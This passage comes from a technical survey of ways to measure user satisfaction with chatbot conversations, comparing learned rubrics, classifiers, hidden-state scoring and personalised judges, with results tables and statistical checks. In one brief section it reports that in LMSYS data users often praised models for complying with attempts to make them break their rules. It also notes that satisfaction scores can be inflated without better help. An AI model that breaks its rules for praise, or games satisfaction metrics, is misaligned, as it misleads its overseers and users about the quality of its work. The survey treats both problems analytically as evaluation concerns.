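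SPUR gives one verdict on a whole conversation, but a developer may want to know which reply went wrong. PRAISE, the method in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, classifies each user message as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. It drafts and selects items as well, but scores them without an LLM judge:

1. GPT-4 writes statements such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly".
2. For each statement, GPT-3.5 invents five messages that a user might write in that situation.
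3. An embedding model measures how similar a real message is to each of the five, and a program adds up the similarities.
4. A logistic regression predicts satisfaction from these sums. The program keeps new statements that improve its predictions on validation data, then shows GPT-4 which statements worked and which did not before the next round.

The table shows F1 averaged equally over the three classes.

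| Method | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAISE | 57.3 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| ASAP | 54.9 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| USDA | 48.9 | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 43.8 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| SPUR | 36.4 | 32.1 | 42.3 |

SPUR came last of these five methods on all three collections, but it has no neutral verdict, so the researchers had to add one for scores close to zero. The trained methods also had thousands of labelled messages to learn from. With that many labels, ASAP came within 0.7 to 3.9 points of PRAISE. Much of PRAISE's lead over SPUR may therefore come from fitting a classifier to many labels at the right level rather than from better statements.

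PRAISE takes little compute because it scores new messages using only embeddings, without a language model. But it compares only the user's words with the invented examples. One of its signs of dissatisfaction is "User declines with 'No'", yet a user may also say no when the assistant asks whether there is anything else. PRAISE also can't detect a bad reply if the user never reacts to it.

### Reading a score from a model's internal states

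BoRP, from Sun and colleagues at Alibaba, calculates a score from the model's hidden states, whereas most judges write out their scores. As in its drafting stage, it subtracts the states after a negative prompt from those after a positive one, but both prompts now include the finished 1–5 scale. It then appends two numbers to the resulting vector, its length and its distance from the average. A partial least squares regression, which AutoMetrics also uses for its weights, converts the result into a score.

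BoRP trains its regression on 700 conversations that experts rated from 1 to 5. Because middling conversations are common, the regression would tend to predict middling scores for everything. BoRP counters this by sampling unusual conversations more often during training. Without this step, agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

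| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| BoRP with Qwen3-14B | 0.80 |
| BoRP with an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-Max, writing a score | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B, writing a score | 0.62 |
| M-Prometheus, a 14-billion-parameter model trained as a judge | 0.49 |

The same 14-billion-parameter model agreed with the experts much better when BoRP predicted scores from its hidden states than when the model wrote the scores itself. Scoring 100,000 conversations cost about $4 with the smaller BoRP model and $124 with Qwen3-Max. A company could therefore score all of its traffic and have people check only doubtful cases. To find these, BoRP also predicts a score from a middle layer of the model. An error is likely when the two predictions differ greatly.

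These results show an advantage over judges that write a score, but not over learned items, since the main comparison included neither SPUR nor RUBICON. BoRP produces scores without explanations and needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell models as a service generally don't provide. Sun and colleagues also expect it to be weaker on tasks that need careful reasoning, such as debugging, and in conversations where users give little feedback, which are the conditions RUBICON was designed for.

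### Predicting one user's verdict

Methods that predict the average user's reaction may do badly for individuals. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,474 assistant replies that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 while planning trips, gifts, recipes or courses of study. All the judges used Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for finding dissatisfied turns |
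|---|---|---|
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Four generic judges | 0.16–0.21 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Rating of a similar past turn by the same user | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The correlation puts the SPUR-style rubric at some disadvantage because the rubric gave only two verdicts. The researchers converted these to scores of 3 and 4, which could not match the full range of ratings. The rubric did slightly better than all the generic judges at finding turns where the user was dissatisfied.

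The best method also learns criteria from labels, but separately for each user. A language model compares replies that the user rated 3 with those rated 4 to work out the minimum the user will accept, and 4s with 5s to work out what the user considers excellent. These ratings come from other kinds of task, so a user's reactions to gift ideas might help the judge score a travel plan. A program then ranks the new replies by the judge's scores and assigns ratings in the same proportions as the user's past ratings. If someone gave a 5 to 30% of past replies, the top 30% of new ones get a 5.

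Copying the user's rating of a similar past turn worked almost as well, measured by correlation. Much of the predictability of ratings therefore seems to come from users' habits, such as how often they give a 5. Knowing these habits helps predict individual ratings, but it doesn't help a developer judge whether a reply was good. The participants were also mostly Chinese students. Using a stronger judge, GPT-5.4 mini, improved agreement only moderately on a subset of 20 users, from a weighted kappa of 0.34 to 0.42.

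Even a rough user profile can help when there is no history of ratings. In *UXBench Pro*, telling the best reward model the user's age group, region, education and feedback habits raised its accuracy from 77% to 82%, close to the 83% of human annotators. Accuracy improved most where the responses differed in style, from 62% to 76%. It did not improve where the model had to recognise the user's current situation or underlying need, probably because the conversation already contained that information.

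### How the conversation unfolds

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, predicted satisfaction without giving their model any of the text. They converted each message into an embedding and calculated features such as how much the assistant repeated itself, how far the conversation drifted from the user's goal, and how long the pauses were. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict satisfaction from these features. The data came from about 2,100 conversations that the participants had rated.

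The test was to pick the more satisfying of two conversations, for users who were not in the training data. Accuracy was 68.2% with the features alone and 70.0% with a language model that read the transcripts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model that combined both reached 80.2%.

The combination helped because the methods made different mistakes. They disagreed on 38.7% of the pairs, and always choosing the method that was right would have given roughly 88% accuracy. The features did better on brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), and the transcript reader did better on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where users tend to say more clearly whether they are satisfied. The meaning of a feature also depends on the task, as drifting from the original goal was a bad sign in troubleshooting but not in creative work.

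The transcript reader gave only an overall score, so it is unclear how much these features would add to a learned rubric. A rubric item about repeated diagnostic steps, for example, already covers some of the same information. But a judge that reads a plain transcript cannot see how long the user waited, so timing is an obvious feature to add.

### Which method suits which situation

No published test compares all of these methods on the same conversations, and their labels and judges differ too much to support a single ranking. The amount of labelled data available is probably the best guide to choosing a method. A developer with no labels can start with a strong model's overall score, provided it tracks quality better than conversation length does on a small hand-checked sample. Reusing another product's rubric is riskier, as the results on MWOZ and SGD show.

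Learned rubrics make the most sense when a developer has roughly 80 to a few hundred labelled conversations from a narrow domain. Classifiers did worse than SPUR with so few labels, and existing metrics are unlikely to cover the task. For a general chatbot, the gain over existing metrics may be too small to justify the work. With thousands of labels, a classifier or a reward model trained on the product's own users will probably predict better, and rubric scores can serve as extra inputs. BoRP suits an intermediate number of labels. It needs only several hundred expert ratings, but it also needs a model whose hidden states the developer can read.

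The labels should also match what the team wants to learn. A team that wants to find the reply that went wrong needs ratings of individual turns, and a PRAISE-style classifier suits that better than SPUR does. A team that personalises its assistant needs each user's past ratings, or at least a profile of each user. The average over many users is usually enough for comparing two versions of a product.

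Accuracy aside, the items in a learned rubric can show a developer what to change, which a reward model or a hidden-state score cannot do alone. A team with heavy traffic could score every conversation with a method that takes little compute, then use a learned rubric to examine the ones that score badly.

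## Can rubrics be drafted and selected without labelled conversations?

A developer with no labelled conversations can have a language model write rubric items from the task alone, but such rubrics are much less accurate than human-written ones. Most methods therefore replace the quality labels with human choices between two responses, the difference between a strong and a weak model, or experts' votes on the items. Nearly all tests so far concern single responses, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work on whole conversations.

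### Items written from the prompt alone

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far model-written rubrics fall short. It uses 1,147 hard pairs of responses from existing datasets in which people had already chosen the better response. In some, the worse response looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has more formatting or sounds more confident. In others, the user left some requirements unstated, or a response contains faulty reasoning.

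Two annotators independently wrote yes/no items for each request without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged their lists and kept only the points both annotators agreed on, usually four to six. Language models then chose between the responses without a rubric, with a rubric they had written, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
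| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, and a judge biased toward length and formatting can do worse. For the three strongest judges in the table, a self-written rubric added only 2 to 3 points, while the human rubric added at least 25. There is little sign that this problem disappears as models improve. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the same pairs, and it scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own.

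More computation did not close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 32 rubrics per request instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Repeated rounds of revision changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% when given only two of the human-written items, so the judges' difficulty was writing good items rather than applying them.

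One request reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the assistant to notice the omission and ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks. Writing more rubrics of this kind would only add more checks on the arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's rubric items with the human ones. Five ways of prompting a model recovered 26% to 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the model's items matched no human item. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched items hallucinations, which is too harsh, because an item may be useful even if the annotators didn't think of it. The method that recovered the most human items started from general criteria that people had chosen.

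Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found a similar mismatch on health questions. They had Qwen3-14B write rubric items and compared them with physicians' items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. They matched each item in one list with the most similar item in the other. The matched items shared little wording, and a language model rated them only moderately similar in meaning. The generated items captured the general intent but missed much of the clinical detail.

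The match improved when they retrieved the physicians' rubrics for similar questions and showed the model up to 20 at a time. This requires a library of human-written rubrics but no labelled conversations, so a team could reuse rubrics from its earlier evaluations. It is less risky than applying another product's rubric unchanged, as in the SPUR experiment, because the model can adapt the examples to the new question. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and a larger one might need less help.

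A rubric written from the prompt alone can be worse than no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with such a rubric. When GPT-4o saw eight sample responses before writing the rubric, its accuracy reached 66.8%. However, in three other combinations of judge and benchmark, accuracy with rubrics written with samples was still 1 to 2.4 points lower than without a rubric.

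### When does revising a draft help?

If first drafts are poor, a developer might try to improve them. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, compared several ways of doing so on 750 RubricBench pairs:

- **Better instructions:** They told the model to write items that fit the task, distinguish between responses and get consistent answers from different judges.
- **Selection by behaviour:** The model drafted several revisions, and two judges scored six sample responses of varying quality with each. A program then favoured revisions whose scores varied between responses but not between judges.
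- **Both:** They first removed revisions that did not fit the task, then selected by behaviour.

| Method | Selected revisions that did not fit the task | Accuracy, average of two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct drafting | – | 48.1% |
| Better instructions | 0% | 48.4% |
| Selection by behaviour | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| Both | 0% | 49.9% |

Combining the two did best, but it led direct drafting by only about 14 pairs out of 750, and all four methods performed close to chance. With one of the two judges, better instructions alone slightly outperformed the combination.

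Selecting items by behaviour favoured those that varied most between responses, but nearly a fifth of them did not fit the task. For example, an item that rewards headings might clearly separate the six samples even if the user wanted a one-line answer. The measure of variation also ignores direction, so an item that always favours the worse response can score as highly as one that always favours the better response. A quality label would distinguish the two.

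Qian and colleagues then built ARTS-Hybrid, a full method that splits broad criteria into narrower ones and applies both checks at each split. On six other sets of response pairs, a judge using its rubrics was 1 to 10 points more accurate than the same judge without a rubric. Rubrics written from the prompt alone were worse than no rubric on three of the six sets. Revision therefore seems worthwhile when the developer checks the items against both the task and actual responses, though the benefit is often small.

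### Items from preference pairs

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. The judgment is still a label, but a team can collect it by, for example, showing users two answers side by side, which may be easier than getting ratings of whole conversations. A language model can then draft rubric items by looking for what the chosen response has and the rejected one lacks.

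Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *OpenRubrics* to create a large collection of rubrics. They prompt the model to write "hard rules", which cover explicit requirements such as a limit of two paragraphs, and "principles", which cover general qualities such as original expression. The model then judges the pair again with the new rubric, and a program discards the rubric if the verdict differs from the human one. *CDRRM* (2026) has a similar check.

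This check is weak when there is only one pair per prompt. A useless rubric would pass half the time by luck. The model also wrote the rubric after seeing both responses and the verdict, so the rubric may reflect an accidental difference between the responses. RUBICON's selection step is stricter in this respect because it tests each item on many conversations.

#### Support Vector Rubrics

Sun and colleagues also test items on many pairs. Their method, SVR, learns one large bank of items and picks a few for each prompt. They trained it on about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3, an open collection of human preferences. It works as follows:

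1. A language model reads each pair and proposes two to six items that the chosen response satisfies better than the rejected one. A program merges near-duplicates into a bank.
2. A judge compares the two responses on each item. The score z is +1 if only the chosen response passes, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 if the verdicts are the same. The judge also says which response is better on that item, which adds or subtracts 0.25.
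3. A small neural network, the selector, looks at the words in the prompt and decides which items are relevant. It gives most of them a relevance of zero.
4. A program learns an importance weight for each item and calculates the margin by which the rubric favours the chosen response:

margin = sum over items of (relevance to the prompt × importance × z)

5. Pairs with a margin of 0.2 or less are "support pairs", which the rubric gets wrong or only just gets right. For each of these, a language model writes another response that looks plausible but is worse than the chosen one.
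6. The model drafts new items from these difficult cases. A program removes near-duplicates and items that have low weights, are rarely selected and help with few support pairs, and the process repeats. Training took three rounds.

The name comes from support vector machines, a method of classification in which the cases nearest the boundary between two classes determine where it lies. In this made-up example, the rubric ranks a pair correctly, but with too small a margin:

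| Item | Relevance × importance | z | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response explains the cause of the error | 0.3 | +1.25 | +0.375 |
| The code runs | 0.4 | +0.25 | +0.100 |
| The code is in a formatted block | 0.3 | −1.25 | −0.375 |
| Margin | | | 0.100 |

Both responses contain code that runs, but the judge prefers the chosen response's code. The rejected response wins on formatting, which offsets the chosen response's better explanation. SVR would therefore use this pair to look for more rubric items, and could also learn to give formatting less weight.

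The finished bank has 1,024 items. For a new prompt, SVR picks six of them before the judge sees any response. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% accuracy as the judge with these items, compared with 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with its own. Four other judges using the bank scored between 77% and 82%.

Learning the weights mattered more than any other part of the method. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected items equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%. It fell to 73.5% when they asked the model what makes a good response instead of what distinguishes the two responses. With a single item per prompt, accuracy was 81.5%, so the other five added little.

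SVR and the human rubrics reached similar accuracy but disagreed on 27% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of these. SVR lacked an item on whether the response does what the user asked. When a user wanted a self-introduction polished, it ranked a list of suggestions above the polished text.

#### Quirks of the pairs

Items drafted from preference pairs can reflect their quirks. Of the 159 items about code in SVR's bank, 118 concern format, because the HelpSteer3 annotators' choices often depended on how the code was presented. The bank has only 33 safety items because few of the pairs involve refusals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may also contain biases from the data and the models, especially on subjective or culturally sensitive topics.

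SVR's success on RubricBench also may not carry over to other material. RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the benchmark, but the remaining examples may still contain similar kinds of prompts and preferences. On three broader benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. On the safety parts of two of them, it scored 9 to 11 points lower than the judge alone.

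It is also unclear what the items measure. Nearly half of RubricBench concerns code, science or mathematics, but the selector chose code items only 32 times and science and mathematics items twice in about 45,700 selections. (That total is too high for six items per pair, so it may cover several runs.) About a third of the selections were safety items, some of them broad, such as one about avoiding misinformation. SVR got 83.4% of the code pairs right almost entirely with items that were not about code. A developer could use such a rubric to choose between two responses, but not to find out what was wrong with the code.

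A team without human preferences could have a model create the response pairs. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) develops a rubric from a single query this way. The same model normally writes the rubric items, produces and edits the responses, and compares them, so its blind spots can affect both the items and the evidence for them.

### Items that a strong model satisfies more often

A cheaper source of evidence is the difference in ability between two models. If a stronger model usually gives better responses, a useful item should be true of its responses more often than of a weaker model's. The strong-weak edge measures this:

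edge = share of the strong model's responses that satisfy the item − share of the weak model's responses that satisfy it

An item's edge is calculated in the same way as its separation in RUBICON, with "strong" and "weak" in place of "good" and "poor". If four of five strong responses and one of three weak ones satisfy an item, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. An item with a negative edge may reward the wrong thing.

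The models can also help with drafting. *QUBRIC* (2026) has a language model write items based on the differences between one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. It also has the language model write items on what the responses have in common, since an essential requirement that both meet would not show up as a difference.

#### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

In Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), Shen and colleagues introduced filtering rubric items by comparing responses from strong and weak models. A model first drafts about seven items from eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy an item, RRD treats it as too broad and has the model split it into narrower ones. It then drops items that repeat others and items that favour responses from Llama 3 8B, the weak model, over those from GPT-4o.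 The loop ends after 15 rejected proposals, usually with about 20 items.

Having more items helps less when their errors are correlated. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate. If all items are equally reliable and equally correlated, the limit depends on the number of items m and the correlation r between their errors through

effective number of items = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

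With r = 0.2, seven items are worth about 3.2 independent ones, twenty are worth about 4.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only five. Splitting items is therefore most useful when the new ones fail in different situations.

RRD also uses whitening, which reduces the weights of correlated items. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the items' scores, the weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2) × 1, where 1 is a vector of ones. This needs no labels because the covariances come from the scores alone. Suppose items A, B and C have equal variance, B and C have a correlation of 0.9, and A is uncorrelated with both. Equal weights would give B and C 67% of the total, and whitening gives them 59%. Counting them as one item would give them 50%, so whitening removes a little under half of the double counting.

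With GPT-4o as the judge, RRD raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 67.1% to 73.7% on PPE, a collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. Whitening added about 2.5 to 4 points over equal weights, but Qian and colleagues found almost no benefit when they applied it to their own rubrics.

Much of the gain on JudgeBench depended on the sample responses. Accuracy was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, and adding samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 11 points. Shen and colleagues credit the variety of reasoning styles. Another possibility is that Gemini solved problems that GPT-4o could not, and its answers were incorporated into the rubric items. That would help on questions with a single correct answer, but much less when judging whether a conversation was useful.

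The gain also disappeared on harder pairs. Sun and colleagues rebuilt RRD from its published description and got 57.6% on RubricBench, slightly less than with rubrics the judge wrote itself. Their version may differ from the original, whose code was not available. It needed about 238 judgments of sample responses for each prompt before scoring could begin.

#### When the stronger model is not better

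Shen and colleagues point out that people may prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal, and that a stronger model does not always do better on these. They recommend turning off the filter in such cases, or comparing several strong models. For example, if a team wants shorter answers, the filter could remove its most useful rubric item because the strong model writes longer answers.

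#### Rubricon

*Rubricon*, from the company Handshake AI, makes more use of the edge. After choosing the draft with the highest average edge out of five, it looks for missing items in four steps:

1. **Gap fill** takes useful items from the four rejected drafts.
2. **Prompt coverage** breaks the prompt into separate requirements and adds items for any that the rubric does not cover.
3. **Negative probing** has a model write deliberately bad responses that the rubric might miss. A reviewer model, which does not see the rubric, looks for faults, and these become new items.
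4. **Completeness probing** has a model write a response that satisfies every item. The reviewer looks for what is still missing.

Finally, a pruning step removes items with an edge below −0.10 and items that a weak or evasive response could satisfy. The addition and pruning steps can then run again.

To test the rubrics, the researchers ranked eight models' responses to each task, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two rankings across four benchmarks.

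| Stage | Average number of items | Correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Best of five drafts | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| After gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| After prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| After negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| After completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| After pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD, the next best method. Choosing the best draft contributed only 0.005 of the total gain of 0.069. Negative probing, which doesn't use the edge, contributed more than any other step. It finds faults that the existing items miss, whereas the selection step can only choose among drafts the model has already produced.

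The edge is also a rough estimate, because *Rubricon* calculates it from only five GPT-5.1 responses and three Llama 3.1 8B responses. If all three weak responses satisfy an item and one of the five strong ones does not, the edge is −0.20 and *Rubricon* drops the item. GPT-5.1 both writes the items and supplies the strong responses, so the edge may partly favour its own style, and judges can share this bias.

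A correlation of 0.428 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts. The researchers also gave the pipeline expert reasoning or example answers on two of the four benchmarks. RRD received the same material, so the comparison is fair, but the scores do not measure how well either works without human input. On the other two benchmarks, where neither had this material, Rubricon scored 0.424 and 0.385, ahead of RRD's 0.394 and 0.316.

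On RubricBench, its rubrics matched people's preferences between responses 59.8% of the time. A coding agent free to build rubrics by any method reached 59.3%, so the difference could easily be chance. These figures cover only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10 and are not comparable with the other RubricBench results above. The researchers recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

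### Items that experts vote for

Experts can also judge the items instead of the conversations. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), which covers medical dialogues, keeps an item if a majority of experts vote for it. If three experts each judge an item correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Judging 100 items this way takes 300 short judgments. This may be quicker than reading 100 long conversations, and it avoids sharing users' conversations with the experts.

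Experts can tell whether an item fits the task, but not whether it separates good conversations from poor ones. In the study of coding agents described earlier, for example, many features edited by experts did not track success in real use. Voting complements the strong-weak edge because experts can reject items that reward the strong model's habits, and the edge can be used to find items that never separate the strong model from the weak one.

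### What whole conversations would require

RubricBench, OpenRubrics, SVR, RRD and Rubricon were tested on individual responses, and Rubricon explicitly excluded multi-turn tasks. HealthBench includes longer conversations, but Dhole and Agichtein note that its rubrics grade only the assistant's next reply. So none of these tests shows whether the methods can detect that an assistant forgot an earlier instruction or took ten messages to solve a simple problem.

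Comparing models is harder in a conversation because the user's messages depend on the assistant's. If a strong assistant asks for a file and a weak one guesses at a fix, the two conversations soon diverge. A developer could have a simulated user pursue the same goal with both, using the same background facts. But items about the user's reactions, such as "the user confirms that the problem is solved", would then measure the simulator's behaviour as well as the assistant's. The developer could instead copy a real conversation up to some point and have both models write the next reply, which keeps the comparison fair but tests only single responses.

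Some useful items could also get the wrong sign. For example, a weak model has more chances to satisfy "the assistant corrects its mistake when the user points it out" because it makes more mistakes, while a strong model may have none to correct. If the judge answers "no" when there was no mistake, the item's edge would be negative and the pruning step would remove it. The developer should calculate the edge only over conversations where the item applies, and reverse the sign for DSAT items.

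More samples would be necessary too. With five strong and three weak conversations, the standard error of the edge can be as high as 0.37, so even a large difference could be due to chance. With 50 of each, it is at most 0.10. Collecting that many is easier if one rubric covers a whole product, as in RUBICON, because the developer can combine conversations from many tasks. Most of the methods here write a new rubric for every prompt, so they cannot combine conversations this way. SVR's shared bank is the closest to what a product team needs, but its selector would have to choose items based on the user's goal or the type of task, since it is often unclear from the first message what will matter later.

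## Does separating labelled conversations amount to measuring quality?

A rubric can separate conversations labelled good from those labelled poor without measuring quality. The separation can be due to chance, especially when the developer chose the items from a large pool. Some items only detect how the user reacted, which is close to reading the label itself. The labels may also be a poor record of quality. Ordinary held-out testing detects only the first problem, so the other two need different checks.

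### Separation by luck

Suppose a language model drafts 100 SAT items and 100 DSAT items, and none of their scores are related to quality. A judge scores 25 good and 25 poor conversations on every item. Assume the scores on each item have a standard deviation of 3 points and the items are independent of one another.

The true separation of each item is zero, but the averages of two groups of 25 will differ by chance. The standard error gives the typical size of this difference:

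standard error = 3 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.85 points

The developer keeps the ten best items of each kind, the top tenth. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so

separation of a selected item ≈ 1.755 × 0.85 = 1.49 points

separation of the rubric ≈ 20 × 1.49 ≈ 30 points

The expected separation on held-out conversations is zero, but the rubric would look accurate on the conversations used to select it. There, NetSAT would have a standard deviation of about 13 within each group (3 × √20), and the midpoint between the two group averages would be 15 points from each. About 87% of the verdicts would therefore be right, compared with 50% on new conversations.

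A useless rubric's apparent separation grows with the size of the rubric pool and shrinks as the developer adds labelled conversations. The table shows this separation with ten conversations of each kind.

| Candidates of each kind | 25 good and 25 poor conversations | 100 good and 100 poor conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 100 | 30 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 23 |

RUBICON's separation of 27.4 is close to the 30 in this example, but it was measured on held-out conversations, so luck in selection cannot explain it. Biyani and colleagues do not report the separation on their training conversations, so it is unclear how much it shrank on new ones.

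Real items also overlap, which makes a single held-out test less certain. If every pair of items were equally correlated once their signs were aligned, the correlation of −0.69 between RUBICON's SAT and DSAT scores would imply a correlation of about 0.18 between individual items. With that much overlap, the useless rubric's apparent separation would fall only slightly, to 27, but the standard error of its separation on 50 held-out conversations would rise from 3.8 to 8 points, giving a 95% interval of about ±16. On these assumptions, RUBICON's 27.4 is clearly above zero, but the retrained SPUR rubric's 3.0 could easily be due to chance.

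#### Guarding against luck

A developer with few conversations can average the held-out results over many random splits, but has to draft and select rubric items again for each split. The average tests the procedure rather than one rubric, since each split produces different items. The splits share conversations, so 100 of them provide much less certainty than 100 tests on separate conversations would.

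Shuffling the labels is an easier check on selection because it reuses the existing scores and needs no new calls to the judge. The developer randomly reassigns "good" and "poor" among the training conversations, runs the selection again, and repeats this a few hundred times. If shuffled labels typically produce a separation of 30, a separation of 35 with the real labels is weak evidence. The check does not cover drafting, because the language model saw the real labels when it wrote the items.

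The developer can estimate an interval around a held-out result with the bootstrap, by resampling the held-out good and poor conversations with replacement and recalculating the separation each time. The middle 95% of the recalculated values gives an approximate interval.

A held-out set also becomes a less reliable test as a team compares more rubrics on it. If a team tests ten useless rubrics on the same conversations, the best rubric's separation will average about 12 points when the standard error is 8. The team should compare its rubrics on one set and keep another for a single final test.

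### Items that detect the user's reaction

Biyani and colleagues give "the user explicitly thanks the assistant" as an example item. This item would probably predict a thumbs-up on any number of held-out conversations, because a pleased user is likely to both say thanks and give a thumbs-up. But it does not show what pleased the user or whether the answer was correct. If a developer made the assistant end every reply by asking whether it had helped, users might say thanks more often, which would raise the score without making the help any better.

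Such items also can be scored only after the user has replied. *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between estimating satisfaction before and after the user's next message. Estimating it beforehand is harder, but can help a system adjust before the user gets annoyed. If a team tests a new version of its assistant on old prompts, these items can't be scored because no user has reacted to the new replies.

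#### The case for keeping them

Users' reactions reveal dissatisfaction that they don't report with the rating buttons. In the Google logs that Nam and colleagues studied, software found sentiment in about 13 times as many turns as developers rated with the buttons. Most of it was negative (7% of turns, compared with 1% positive).

The software was reasonably accurate, although it used a simple prompt and Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. Its classifications matched human labels for 75% of a sample of messages, and for 85% of the negative ones. Sentiment was significantly associated with button ratings, although only 32 messages had both a clear sentiment and a rating. Developers who expressed more negative sentiment were also slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following weeks (a correlation of 0.15). At first, the software often misclassified pasted error messages as complaints,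 a problem relevant to any debugging rubric, so Nam and colleagues had to extract the developer's own words and score only those.

Users also notice faults that a language model overlooks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected 1,000 cases in which a user had objected to a reply. Gemini 3 Flash revised each reply with and without the user's objection. It resolved the problem in 89% of cases when given the objection and 70% when not.

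The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the two revisions. In the 215 cases where only the revision based on the objection had resolved the problem, Gemini preferred that revision 34% of the time and otherwise preferred the other one or declared a tie. This figure is uncertain because another model labelled which problems were resolved, and its labels agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher (0.81) when the researchers had planted the errors themselves, but Gemini still chose the corrected reply only 55% of the time. A rubric that ignores users' reactions may therefore miss some of the faults that matter most to them.

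#### Reactions that mislead

A user's reaction may have little to do with the general quality of a reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each objection would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% would. For instance, a user who asks for a pasta recipe may later complain that it isn't vegan. The complaint is useful for personalising the assistant, but the recipe may have been a good answer to the original question.

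Users sometimes praise a model for behaving badly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compares conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly try out models, and WildChat, where they more often do everyday tasks. In LMSYS, many prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its rules, and users praised it for complying. A rubric item that checks for thanks would count these conversations as successes. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were higher quality than average, so the same item may work well for one group of users and badly for another.

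#### Scoring progress on the task

RUBICON addresses this problem by including items about progress on the task, which a judge can score even if the user never comments. These items are also harder to satisfy by making the assistant more charming.

They still do not show that the answer is correct. A judge that reads only the transcript can see that the assistant supplied a fix, but not whether the fix works. Some of RUBICON's learned items are also about gratitude, so the method reduces but does not remove its dependence on users' reactions.

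A developer can measure this dependence by cutting each held-out conversation off just before the user's last message and scoring it again. If the rubric then separates the labelled conversations much less well, its scores depended mostly on the user's verdict. Some users give thanks and then ask something else, so the cut should come early enough to remove every message in which the user comments on the final answer.

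Reaction items are still useful if developers report them separately from items about the assistant's behaviour. They could use a reaction score to find failures in their logs, and a behaviour score to compare versions of the assistant before release. If the assistant scores well on behaviour but users keep complaining, the rubric is probably missing something.

### Labels that misrepresent quality

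Even a rubric that predicts its labels perfectly will repeat their mistakes. The effect depends on whether the mistakes are random. If annotators mislabel a share e of the conversations in each of two equally large groups at random, then

observed separation = true separation × (1 − 2e)

Random labelling mistakes shrink the separation of every item by the same proportion, so they do not favour any item on average. If 10% of labels are wrong, for example, a true separation of 20 appears as 16. The mistakes also make useful items harder to distinguish from items that separate the conversations by chance. More labels help with this, but they do not correct mistakes that follow a pattern.

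When only some users rate their conversations, a rubric learned from their ratings reflects what pleases and annoys those users, and may miss people who give up and leave without rating. To check for this, a team can have annotators label a random sample of all conversations and test the rubric on that sample.

#### Satisfied users with wrong answers

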